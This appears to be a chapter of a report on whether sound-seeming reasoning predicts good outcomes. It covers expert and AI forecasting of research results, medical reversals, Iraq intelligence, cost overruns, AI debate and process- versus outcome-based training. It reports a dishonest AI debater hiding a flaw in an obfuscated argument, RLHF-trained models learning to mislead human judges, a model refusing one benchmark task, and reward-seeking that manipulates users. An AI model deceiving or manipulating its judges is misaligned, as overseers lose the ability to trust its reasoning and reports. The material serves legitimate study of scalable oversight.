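*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could tell which of two methods had done better on the same benchmarks. The pairs came from comparisons in published papers, with the results removed. Twenty-five researchers took part, voting in groups of five on 45 pairs in their own areas. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

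Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the experts had very little shared sense of quality. They also often overrated mathematically complicated methods that did not work, much as readers of forecasts gave too much credit for length.

Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. On the pairs that the experts had judged, it was right 64.4% of the time, with 29 correct answers to the experts' 22, a gap that could be luck. The full test is more convincing. It used 1,585 pairs, each including at least one method published after the model's training data ended, and the trained model was right on 77% of them, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 without this training.

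So descriptions of research ideas do contain clues about their results, even if experts struggle to use them. But the successful version of the system gave only a verdict, with no reasoning for a reviewer to check, which is awkward for process-based supervision. When the researchers instead trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, using examples in which its reasoning had led to the right answer, accuracy fell to 48%. They suspect that the reasoning in those examples was often unsound and had reached the right answer by luck.

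It is less clear how well this skill extends to new ideas. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished projects from the study of 43 ideas, asking it whether each new method had beaten an existing one. The system was right on 21 of 33, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Later work also suggests that experience with results matters more than extra thinking. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) had 13 language models predict the results of AI experiments, using more than 2,600 records from nine research settings. Giving a model knowledge from past experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between its predicted ranking and the actual one by 0.27. This could help more than switching to another model or having the same model reason for longer. When the models chose which experiments to run over several rounds,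 such knowledge increased the best improvement they found by 15.8%. Slow projects lack this kind of record of past results.

### AI systems that get results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured what AI systems achieved when they directed research, instead of asking for predictions. On each of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data, the system being tested proposed an experiment, another AI system carried it out, and the tested system read the results and proposed the next experiment. The tested system could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task.

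Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing experts and models needed to reach a given score. If the best expert took 20 hours and a model took 10, the model was twice as efficient. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide because there were only eight tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of them.

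Jaffe and Sherburn criticise TASTE for scoring models against experts' preferences instead of real outcomes, a problem their own test, TasteVal, avoids. But a system can do well on TasteVal without knowing in advance which plan will work. It can try something, see it fail within hours and change course, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. To test the judgment the minister needs, they would have to make the system commit to a complete plan before the first experiment, then score that plan unchanged.

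## How does convincing reasoning lead to bad results?

A plan that experts approved can go badly through bad luck, but investigators have traced some well-known failures to particular faults in the reasoning or to gaps in what anyone knew. A careful reviewer could have noticed some of these faults at the time, but not all.

### The heart drugs that did their job

In the 1980s, doctors had a persuasive argument for giving drugs such as encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes the philosopher Jeremy Howick's summary of it. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and causes extra beats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled. These beats pump too little blood, and they can turn into fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that quickly kills. The drugs suppress extra beats, so they should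 save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested that conclusion. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats took encainide or flecainide, and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped early, after an average of ten months, because the drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (plausible range 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as common. Yet the drugs did suppress the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. A second trial, of a similar drug, also ended early, in 1992, after more patients died.

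*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scar tissue and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. These drugs slow the heart's electrical signals. In a scarred heart, a slowed signal can circle the scar and set off a new, more dangerous rhythm.

Each step that doctors had checked was true. Heart attacks cause extra beats, people with extra beats die more often, and the drugs suppress the beats. But a sign of danger need not be its cause, so suppressing the beats need not prevent deaths. Grey hair, for example, is associated with a higher risk of death, but dyeing it doesn't lower that risk.

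The problem here was mostly that sound reasoning didn't make a good result likely, because nobody yet knew how the drugs affected survival. A reviewer in 1986 could not have known that the drugs would kill people, but could have seen that no one had counted deaths. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had also already linked flecainide to dangerous heart rhythms, especially in people with heart disease. The philosopher Bennett Holman puts more blame on the drug companies' use of money to influence the evidence than on the reasoning about how the heart works. If he is right, the case for the drugs also looked stronger than it was.

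Doctors may then have applied the trial's warning too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended it to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom CAST had not studied.

### Treatments that trials overturned

We need more than one famous disaster to judge how often accepted treatments fail. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 trials and found 396 medical reversals, which are established practices that a randomised trial finds to be no better than an older or lesser treatment.

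Many of these practices had sensible reasons behind them. Doctors gave stroke patients tight stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, but about 10% of patients developed clots whether or not they wore them, and those who did wear them suffered more harm. In another trial, people on a weight-loss programme who wore activity trackers lost 3.5 kg in two years, while those who recorded their own progress on a website lost 5.9 kg.

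The 396 reversals make up 13% of the 3,017 trials, but 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, which could not count as reversals. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share is 24%. Neither figure is a failure rate for medical practices, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals favor surprising results. The reversals also vary in how well they are supported. Systematic reviews, which combine all the evidence on a question, confirmed 209 of them and were inconclusive about 109. The other 78 had no systematic review.

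The share also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* applied a similar method to cancer journals and found 64 reversals, which were 4% of all trials and 13% of those that tested established practices.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They also judged that it had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held stocks of up to 500 tonnes. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry's 2005 report, concludes that these assessments "were all wrong". After the war, investigators found no biological weapons, no large chemical stocks and no attempt to restart the nuclear programme after 1991.

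The analysts' initial assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons again was reasonable. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, and in 1991 the agencies had discovered that it had hidden a much larger nuclear programme than they had suspected. But according to the WMD Commission, the analysts came to presume that the hypothesis was true, and began to read evidence against it as evidence of concealment.

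Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes with exactly the same dimensions as those in its conventional rockets. Most agencies still decided that the tubes were for enriching uranium, and dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active weapons programmes, many analysts concluded that Iraq had fooled the inspectors.

Inspections that found no hidden weapons in Iraq should have made analysts less sure that the weapons existed. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has them and thinks that any one inspection would miss them 80% of the time. After one inspection that finds nothing, the analyst should still be 88% sure, but after ten independent ones, only about 49% sure.

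The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes another fault, which it calls layering. The agencies concluded that Iraq was making chemical weapons largely because they had judged that it was moving them, and they had judged that largely because they took one particular tanker truck as a sign of weapons activity. Each step added doubt, but the estimate did not reflect the combined uncertainty. The agencies also relied on one man, code-named Curveball, for nearly all their information about mobile biological laboratories, and he had made it up.

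A reviewer with the underlying reports could have noticed much of this. Policymakers who read only the estimate could not, because it presented analysts' judgments as facts. More reviewers might not have helped. The agencies approved the estimate eight days after circulating a first draft, without consulting outside experts. An official who oversaw the work told the Senate committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". If he was right, their agreement would have added little, as with the 50 experts who all learned about screening from the same hospital trials.

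### Would better reasoning have found the truth?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had studied the Iraq intelligence failure for the US government, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without leading them to a fundamentally different conclusion. He likens the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit against Saddam Hussein but not to convict him of a crime. The inquiries, by contrast, leave the impression that careful analysts would have got Iraq right.

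Jervis has some good evidence for this. Intelligence services in other countries, including countries that opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Even the American dissenters stayed fairly close to the consensus. The State Department's analysts said the evidence did not establish that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but they did not say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding it. The Energy Department's analysts correctly rejected the claim that the tubes were for enriching uranium but still agreed that the nuclear programme had restarted.

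Jervis also suspects the inquiries of outcome bias, though he doesn't use the term. He doubts that anyone would have condemned the same methods if the invaders had found weapons. The Senate committee's staff tried to ignore post-war discoveries until they had finished reviewing the earlier evidence, and the committee accepts that skilful analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis completely right. But Jervis thinks its report was the most biased in this way, because it almost always treated the inferences that proved correct as the reasonable ones.

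Neither inquiry found evidence that political pressure, the other popular explanation, had changed the analysts' judgments. Jervis largely agrees, because the same agencies resisted strong pressure to link Saddam to the attacks of September 11. In a published exchange of letters with Powers, he writes that he would have liked to blame President Bush and Vice President Cheney for the failure but that his research did not support this. He does suspect that analysts stopped examining the evidence closely once they saw war coming, which may explain why they did not reconsider when the inspectors found nothing.

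If Jervis is right, the estimate looked much sounder than it was, and even a sound estimate would probably have favoured the wrong answer. Better reasoning could have fixed only the first problem. It would still have been valuable, since a minister who is told "probably" instead of "certainly" has more reason to wait for the inspectors.

### When people adapt to the plan

Iraq's use of front companies was one of the clues that misled the analysts. Iraq bought equipment through these companies that could have civilian or military uses, and analysts reasoned that nobody would hide a legitimate purchase. But the secrecy was partly a result of sanctions, under which the United Nations controlled the country's imports.

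But Iraqi buyers had adapted to the controls. According to the Senate committee, they used front companies for purely civilian goods too. The UN often refused to approve materials with possible weapons uses, even when Iraq needed them for something else. The official route was also slow, and secret deals made it easier for managers and officials to take a cut.

The controls on Iraq's trade gave buyers reasons to hide ordinary purchases too, which made secrecy a much weaker clue that goods were for weapons. Suppose buyers hide 80% of weapons purchases and 10% of ordinary ones. A weapons purchase is then eight times as likely to be hidden as an ordinary one. If the controls lead buyers to hide 60% of ordinary purchases, a weapons purchase is only 1.3 times as likely to be hidden. A reviewer could have learned about this problem by asking the analysts who monitored Iraq's trade, because they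 had already listed the reasons for the secrecy.

People also respond in ways that make no sense, and these responses are harder to foresee. Jervis points out that Saddam obstructed the inspectors even though this made his overthrow almost certain. American analysts had made a similar mistake in 1962 by failing to foresee that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible, explained that they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake".

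Ben's salt programme faces the same difficulty. Food companies might replace the salt with another unhealthy ingredient, or people might add more salt at the table. A small trial could show what people do at home, but few companies would change their recipes for a trial in ten towns.

### Why big projects go over budget

Planners of large construction projects often fail to use good evidence that is available to them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites a study of major projects in 20 countries in which nine out of ten projects cost more than planned. In a separate study of 44 urban railways, the average overrun was 45% after inflation, and a quarter of the railways went over budget by at least 60%.

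The psychological explanation is the planning fallacy, which *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) traces to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Planners concentrate on how their own project should unfold and neglect how similar projects turned out. They can often defend every line of the budget. Suppose 20 things could go wrong with a tramline, each with a 10% chance of happening and each adding 10% to the budgeted cost. Planners can reasonably expect that any one of them won't happen, but if they leave all 20 out of the budget, the tramline will cost 20% more than budgeted on average.

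Bent Flyvbjerg, one of the main researchers on overruns, blames strategic misrepresentation as well as self-deception. According to the summary of his work in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), contractors deliberately underestimate costs to sell projects, and officials do so to win scarce funds.

The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) suggests that optimism explains more when political pressure is low and misrepresentation explains more when it is high. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) likewise proposes that optimism dominates in small projects and misrepresentation in big, prestigious ones. This pattern is plausible but hard to test, because planners who lied about the cost have a reason to say they were too hopeful.

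Others blame what happens after approval, such as changes to a project's scope. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, argues that the root cause is planners' failure to allow for such changes. That is partly true by definition, since any project that goes over budget had a budget that was too small. More usefully, the record of earlier projects suggests that planners could usually have known their budget was too small.

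Overruns can also arise when every planner is honest and unbiased, because the optimizer's curse applies to costs as well as benefits. Suppose ten cities propose tramlines that will each cost €1 billion. Half the estimates are 20% too low and half are 20% too high. If the government funds the five that look cheapest, each will have a budget of €0.8 billion and go over it by 25%.

Selection probably contributes to the railways' 45% average cost overrun, but it could explain all of it only if estimates were very inaccurate or governments were very selective. Suppose all proposals would truly cost the same and the estimating errors follow a bell curve on a percentage scale. To produce that overrun, the typical error would have to be about 20% if governments funded only the tenth of proposals with the lowest estimates, and about 40% if they funded the lowest half. Real governments also choose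 projects for reasons besides cost, which weakens the effect of selection.

A reviewer who sees only the finished budget can't tell which explanation applies. Comparing the budget with the cost of similar projects would alert the reviewer in all three cases, and those figures are usually available before construction starts.

### Errors that nobody can find

An AI system might argue for a new kind of plan using thousands of small claims and no comparable cases. One proposal for checking such arguments is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and break their disagreement into smaller and smaller questions until a human judge can settle one. Proponents hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the opponent's mistake.

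In experiments with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes, but a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides all the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. An honest debater can use a computer to show quickly that the number is not prime without finding its factors, but can't say which claim is false without factoring the number, which would take far too long.

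A judge who could check 20 of the claims would have only a 2% chance of finding the false one. Suppose half of all such arguments have one hidden flaw and the other half have none. After checking 20 claims and finding nothing wrong, the judge should still think there is a 49.5% chance of a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge might notice that the two sides' arguments look very different. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a debater repeatedly chooses claims that support an answer, are probably true if the answer is right, and each have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. The argument then almost certainly contains a false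 claim, but even the person who made it doesn't know where.

As with the aluminium tubes, the reasoning here looks sound but isn't. In this case, however, even a diligent reviewer with all the evidence might not find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that reviewers can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to find any single error, or robust enough that only a large number of errors would undermine it.

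### A reply, and what it assumes

Writing everything out for the judge doesn't always work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a short piece of AI reasoning can become impossibly long when it has to be broken into steps that people can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate. One AI system, the prover, divides its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, not find the flaw. The prover must then choose a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that claim until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover scores points by showing that the estimator's probabilities were wrong.

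Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats this at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover gains little from hiding the flaw because it can't find the flaw either.

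Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own, on average, against any false argument without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. An honest prover with a true answer needs more favourable conditions:

- It must know the right answer to every claim in its argument.
- The person who settles the last question must judge it correctly.
- The argument must be stable, so that small doubts about the individual claims create only a small doubt about the conclusion.

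An argument's stability can be measured by a number, ρ. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, ρ is 4 for the conclusion that most studies support the drug. For a plan that fails if any one of its 20 steps fails, ρ is 20, because a 1% risk at each step can add up to a 20% risk for the plan.

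The proof guarantees an honest prover a score of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 but 1/160,000 when ρ is 20. A reward as small as the second would probably be hard to use in training. The computation the proof allows the estimator also grows at least eightfold with each extra claim per level, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time.

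The 2025 version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem that a July 2026 revision corrects. The result shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't show that developers could train one. The method is also cautious by design, so the prover may lose with a true argument if it depends on a long chain of steps.

### Good judgment without good reasons

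A demand for explicit reasoning can lead reviewers to reject good plans. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write a reasonably short argument that would justify that confidence to a layperson. An expert may rely on concepts learned from many earlier cases, and an explanation without those concepts can be very long and look little like how the expert actually decided.

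An experienced clinic manager might correctly warn the minister that Anna's patients won't keep taking their pills. But the only reason he can give is that he has seen programmes like this before, which looks like a poor argument next to Anna's twenty pages of references.

Writing out reasoning can also make an AI system's predictions worse. Wen and colleagues' system predicted research results well when it gave only a verdict, but no better than chance when it wrote out its reasoning first. A company that refused to use predictions without reasons would have picked the worse version.

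Convincing reasoning can also lead doctors to reject a treatment that works. Doctors long avoided giving beta-blockers to people with heart failure because these drugs can make a weak heart pump less forcefully. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, unexpected findings then led to their widespread use. A reviewer who relied only on the apparent physiology could have wrongly approved flecainide, one of the CAST drugs, after a heart attack and wrongly rejected beta-blockers for heart failure.

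The correct view of Iraq would have looked weak in 2002. An analyst would have had to argue that Saddam had given up his weapons but was behaving as if he still had them, even though this was likely to end his rule. Jervis doubts anyone would have found this credible, and thinks the available evidence arguably fitted the mistaken view just as well as the correct one.

Reviewers who reject proposals that aren't fully explained can lose many good ones. Suppose experts make 100 proposals, 90 of which would work, but can fully justify only 30 of those 90. A reviewer who accepts only those 30 avoids 10 failures but loses 60 successes. However, if most experts who can't justify their proposals are bluffing, the reviewer is right to reject them.

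The minister could tell experts from bluffers by their track records, but the clinic manager may see only two or three ten-year programmes in his career. The minister then has to decide how much to trust the manager with neither good reasons nor a long record to go on.

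## What happens when AI systems are trained on judgments of their reasoning?

When developers train an AI system on reviewers' judgments of its plans, those judgments affect every plan the system writes afterwards, not just whether a ministry adopts the plan under review. Most experiments on this kind of training use math problems with known answers. Researchers can give one system feedback on its steps and another feedback on its answers, then count how many problems each solves.

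### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison, using word problems for schoolchildren. One version of their language model learned to imitate solutions that people had written out step by step. Another wrote its own solutions and learned from the ones that reached the right answer. People then looked for mistakes in samples of solutions whose final answers were correct:

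| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people's steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |

Checking only the answers would have made the two versions look almost equally good. But out of 1,000 problems, the first would get 777 right, about 89 of them with faulty reasoning, while the second would get 765 right, about 151 with faulty reasoning. In one case, the model had to calculate how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly multiplied six masks a day by two, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

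The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. If a mistake counts only when both checkers saw it, the rate is 7.9% for the version trained on answers and 4.8% for the other version. If one checker is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions so that developers can select the best ones or train a system further. One reward model was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right. Its scores agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they trained the system on this reward model's scores instead of directly on right answers, the share of right answers reached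 through faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

In mathematics, a system can learn quite a lot about reasoning from being trained on results. Uesato and colleagues expected this to be less true in other fields. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, but an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

### Picking from 1,860 solutions

A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more human feedback. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. One reward model was trained on these labels and another on whether final answers were right. For each of 500 new problems, each reward model then scored up to 1,860 solutions and selected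 the one with the highest score.

The solution the step-trained reward model scored highest was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the answer-trained model, a difference of 29 problems. Choosing the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time. The step-trained model's lead grew with the number of solutions, which is encouraging because the optimizer's curse also gets worse as that number grows. The step-trained model also did better on 234 problems from recent science and mathematics exams, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

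The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer test. They used the large step-trained model to label identical data in different ways, then trained smaller models on those labels. The models trained on feedback about each step still did better. Answer-based training was weaker partly because it rewarded solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. When the researchers used the large model instead of the answer key to label whole solutions, those with bad reasoning no longer counted as correct, and the model trained on these labels did noticeably better.

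OpenAI called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the method it considered safer also performed better in mathematics. It said nobody knew how far this would extend to other subjects.

Lightman and colleagues did not, however, train the system that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores. Like the ACE forecasters, that system was not rewarded for its judge's approval. The experiment shows that feedback on steps produces a better judge of mathematics, but not what happens when a system is trained to score well with that judge.

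### Step scores without reviewers

Labelling 800,000 steps by hand is expensive, so later developers automated the work, as *PRO-Step* (2026) describes. A model finishes the problem many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If eight out of ten succeed, the score is 0.8. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), combining such estimates with rewards for final answers is less open to gaming than using a trained reward model.

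Other developers dropped step scores altogether. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct final answers. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) report in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has since become increasingly important in training language models, including for programming and using software tools.

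Each automated score is a forecast of the result, not a reviewer's judgment of the reasoning, although the scores resemble process-based supervision. Fan and colleagues point out that a model can still reach a correct answer after a wrong step, for instance by correcting the mistake later. The method also needs many quick results. To score one step of Anna's screening plan this way, the ministry would have to carry out the rest of the programme ten times.

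Work on step scoring has also focused mostly on mathematics and other formal reasoning, where a step's validity depends on logic. *PRO-Step* deals with systems that look up documents, where a reviewer has to check both whether the step follows and whether the documents support it.

### Can results alone teach good steps?

Some theorists doubt that feedback on individual steps is needed. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers a system that learns from a fixed set of past attempts, with only the total reward recorded for each.

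Working out the value of a step from totals is like working out the price of an item from shopping bills. If a loaf and a carton of milk cost €5 together, and two loaves and a carton cost €7, then a loaf costs €2 and the milk costs €3. Shoppers can work out the individual prices because the bills contain different combinations of items.

Jia and colleagues prove that learning from totals works under these conditions:

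- The total reward is the sum of the rewards for the individual steps.
- The true rule for rewarding steps belongs to a known set of candidate rules.
- The past attempts cover what the new strategy will do. No combination of situation and action is more than *C* times as common under the new strategy as in the data.

Leaving out constants and the required level of confidence, the number of past attempts that is enough grows in proportion to:

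*H*³ × *C* × log(number of candidate rules) / *ε*²

Here *H* is the number of steps and *ε* is the acceptable error in predicting a strategy's total reward. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the data needed by eight. This growth is polynomial, meaning that it follows a fixed power of *H*, and it is far slower than exponential growth, in which every extra step multiplies the data needed by a constant factor. Jia and colleagues conclude that, up to polynomial factors, learning from results is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on every step. If learning from results works worse in practice, the cause is probably the training methods.

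The condition on coverage is the hardest to meet. Suppose the new strategy makes each of 20 choices twice as often as the old attempts did. If the system faces the same situations whatever it chose earlier, *C* can be as low as 2. But a language model's situation usually includes everything it has written so far, so the data must cover whole sequences of choices, and *C* is then 2²⁰, or about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a common method of training language models on people's preferences has this problem.

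### How the evidence about early steps fades

Emadi (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Critical Horizon*, arguing that final results contain exponentially less information about a step the earlier it comes.

Suppose a project is always either on track or off track, and has a 5% chance of switching at each step. After 20 steps, a project that started on track has a 56% chance of being on track, compared with 44% for one that started off track. After 50 steps, the chances are 50.3% and 49.7%. Detecting the effect of starting off track from final results alone would require roughly 550 times as many projects after 50 steps as after 20.

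Emadi's general formula gives the greatest distance from the end at which results can still show whether a step was good:

critical horizon ≈ ln(*n* × Δ²) / ln(1/*η*)

In this formula, *n* is the number of results, Δ² measures how much the situation just after a good step differs from the situation just after a bad one, and *η* is the largest share of that difference that can remain after each later step. With a million results and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if *η* is 0.9 and about 32 if *η* is 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds only about seven steps when *η* is 0.9. With the same Δ² and ten results, which is more than a ministry is likely to have from ten-year programmes, the horizon is roughly zero.

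Rerunning a plan many times from the same point is of limited help because the runs tend to succeed or fail together. In Emadi's tests with a language model, the correlation between runs was about 0.49, so even a large number of runs gave no more information than about two independent ones. The same limit applies to the minister's advisers when their errors are related.

Checking partway through works much better, because evidence about a step only has to last until the next check. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best when evidence fades at a constant rate. Unless the number of checks grows almost in proportion to the length of the process, the data needed grows faster than any fixed power of that length. In one of Emadi's examples, a chip factory has 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. At *η* = 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection before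 the end.

### Do the two theories conflict?

The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Emadi says that Jia and colleagues' result does not cover the processes in *The Critical Horizon*, where *C* grows exponentially with the number of steps. When *C* is that large, training could still need an enormous amount of data under Jia and colleagues' guarantee.

Problems with few steps can also be hard to learn from final results alone. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include all three from the more optimistic paper, studies systems that collect their own data as they learn. It finds broad conditions under which final results are enough, but it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features the reward depends on. With feedback on each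 step, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features.

The two theories also address different questions. Jia and colleagues ask how much reward a system would lose, while Emadi asks whether anyone can tell that a particular step was bad. In the 50-step project, a bad start lowers the chance of success by only about half a percentage point, so failing to notice it does little harm.

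Missing an early mistake does much more harm when nothing later can repair it. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each is 95% reliable, and any failure ruins the plan. A plan with a bad first step always fails, but one with a sound first step still succeeds only about 0.6% of the time, so developers would need about 160 such attempts to expect one success. A reviewer who can recognise a bad first step is extremely valuable in this case.

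### Agents can fail without taking a wrong step

Reviewers can only find mistakes in steps that are there. Fan and colleagues came across this problem while training AI judges to assess other systems' work. Each judge wrote out its thinking, marked every step as right or wrong, and then predicted whether the whole attempt had succeeded. Training rewarded only that final prediction, using 3,200 examples in mathematics. The table shows how well two versions of a small model found the first mistake before and after such training, in mathematics and in agent tasks such as researching a question or using software tools:

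| Judge | Mathematics (score out of 100) | Agent tasks (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 63.8 → 77.7 | 42.5% → 45.0% |
| Version built to reason at length | 60.3 → 85.2 | 43.7% → 49.1% |

Judges that learned to predict results also became much better at judging steps in mathematics, but only slightly better in agent tasks. Fan and colleagues think this is because steps and results are less closely linked in agent tasks. A wrong answer in mathematics normally contains a wrong step, but an agent can fail without a clearly wrong step if it leaves out an action, gathers too little evidence or explores something useless.

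Anna's memo had this fault when she left out the largest trial of screening. Every sentence could be true and follow from the one before, so a reviewer grading it sentence by sentence would find nothing to mark down. The reviewer would have to know about the trial or look for it to notice the gap.

Fan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much a judge's written thinking must reveal about the steps:

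information about the steps ≥ difficulty − judge's errors − what the steps leave open

One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose a judge can't tell before thinking whether an attempt succeeded (1 bit of uncertainty), and is wrong 10% of the time afterwards (0.47 bits). If the validity of the steps completely determines success, the judge's thinking must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about which steps are valid. But if someone who knew exactly which steps were valid would still misjudge success 10% of the time, that minimum drops to about 0.06 bits. The judge could then predict success well while knowing almost nothing about which steps were valid.

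The evidence for weaker coupling is indirect, since it rests mainly on the smaller improvement. The two kinds of task used different scales, and the agent tasks may have been too hard for small models. But weaker coupling is a plausible explanation, and a ten-year health programme is much more like an agent task than an arithmetic problem.

Even in mathematics, one model quickly became better at predicting whether solutions were right, while its marking of the steps peaked early and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to detect wrong solutions without locating the errors. A related model with better step-by-step habits improved at both tasks. Developers who tracked only prediction accuracy would have missed this difference.

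### When approval becomes the target

So far, the judges were mostly assessing work by systems that had not been trained to win their approval. Such training turns the judges' approval into a target, and a measure that becomes a target often stops being a good measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose three advisers spend 4, 6 and 8 hours on their memos, and each spends half the time checking evidence and half polishing the prose. Only the checking saves lives. A reviewer's score rises by 1 point for each hour of checking and 2 for each hour of polishing, so the memos score 6, 9 and 12. The scores perfectly rank the advisers by how much evidence they checked.

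Then the ministry starts paying by score. The advisers work the same hours but spend them all on polishing, and their scores rise by a third, to 8, 12 and 16. Nobody checks any evidence, and the scores no longer help predict how many lives a programme will save.

Rewarding a score can also improve plans. If the reviewer had given 2 points for an hour of checking and 1 for an hour of polishing, the advisers would have dropped the polishing and done twice as much checking. The original correlation would have been perfect in that case too, so the ministry can't use it to predict whether rewarding the score will make plans better or worse. That depends on whether the quickest way to earn another point also improves the plan.

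In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training made models' answers convince people more often without making them correct more often. The models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that trains a model to produce answers people approve of. Participants had a few minutes to judge answers to reading questions or programming problems for which the researchers knew the truth. After training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

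The models were small by today's standards, and people with more time would have caught more of the mistakes. Still, the training made the judges less accurate even though it changed only the models. The Good Judgment Project found a milder effect in people. Forecasters who were accountable for their process wrote the most persuasive explanations but made the least accurate forecasts.

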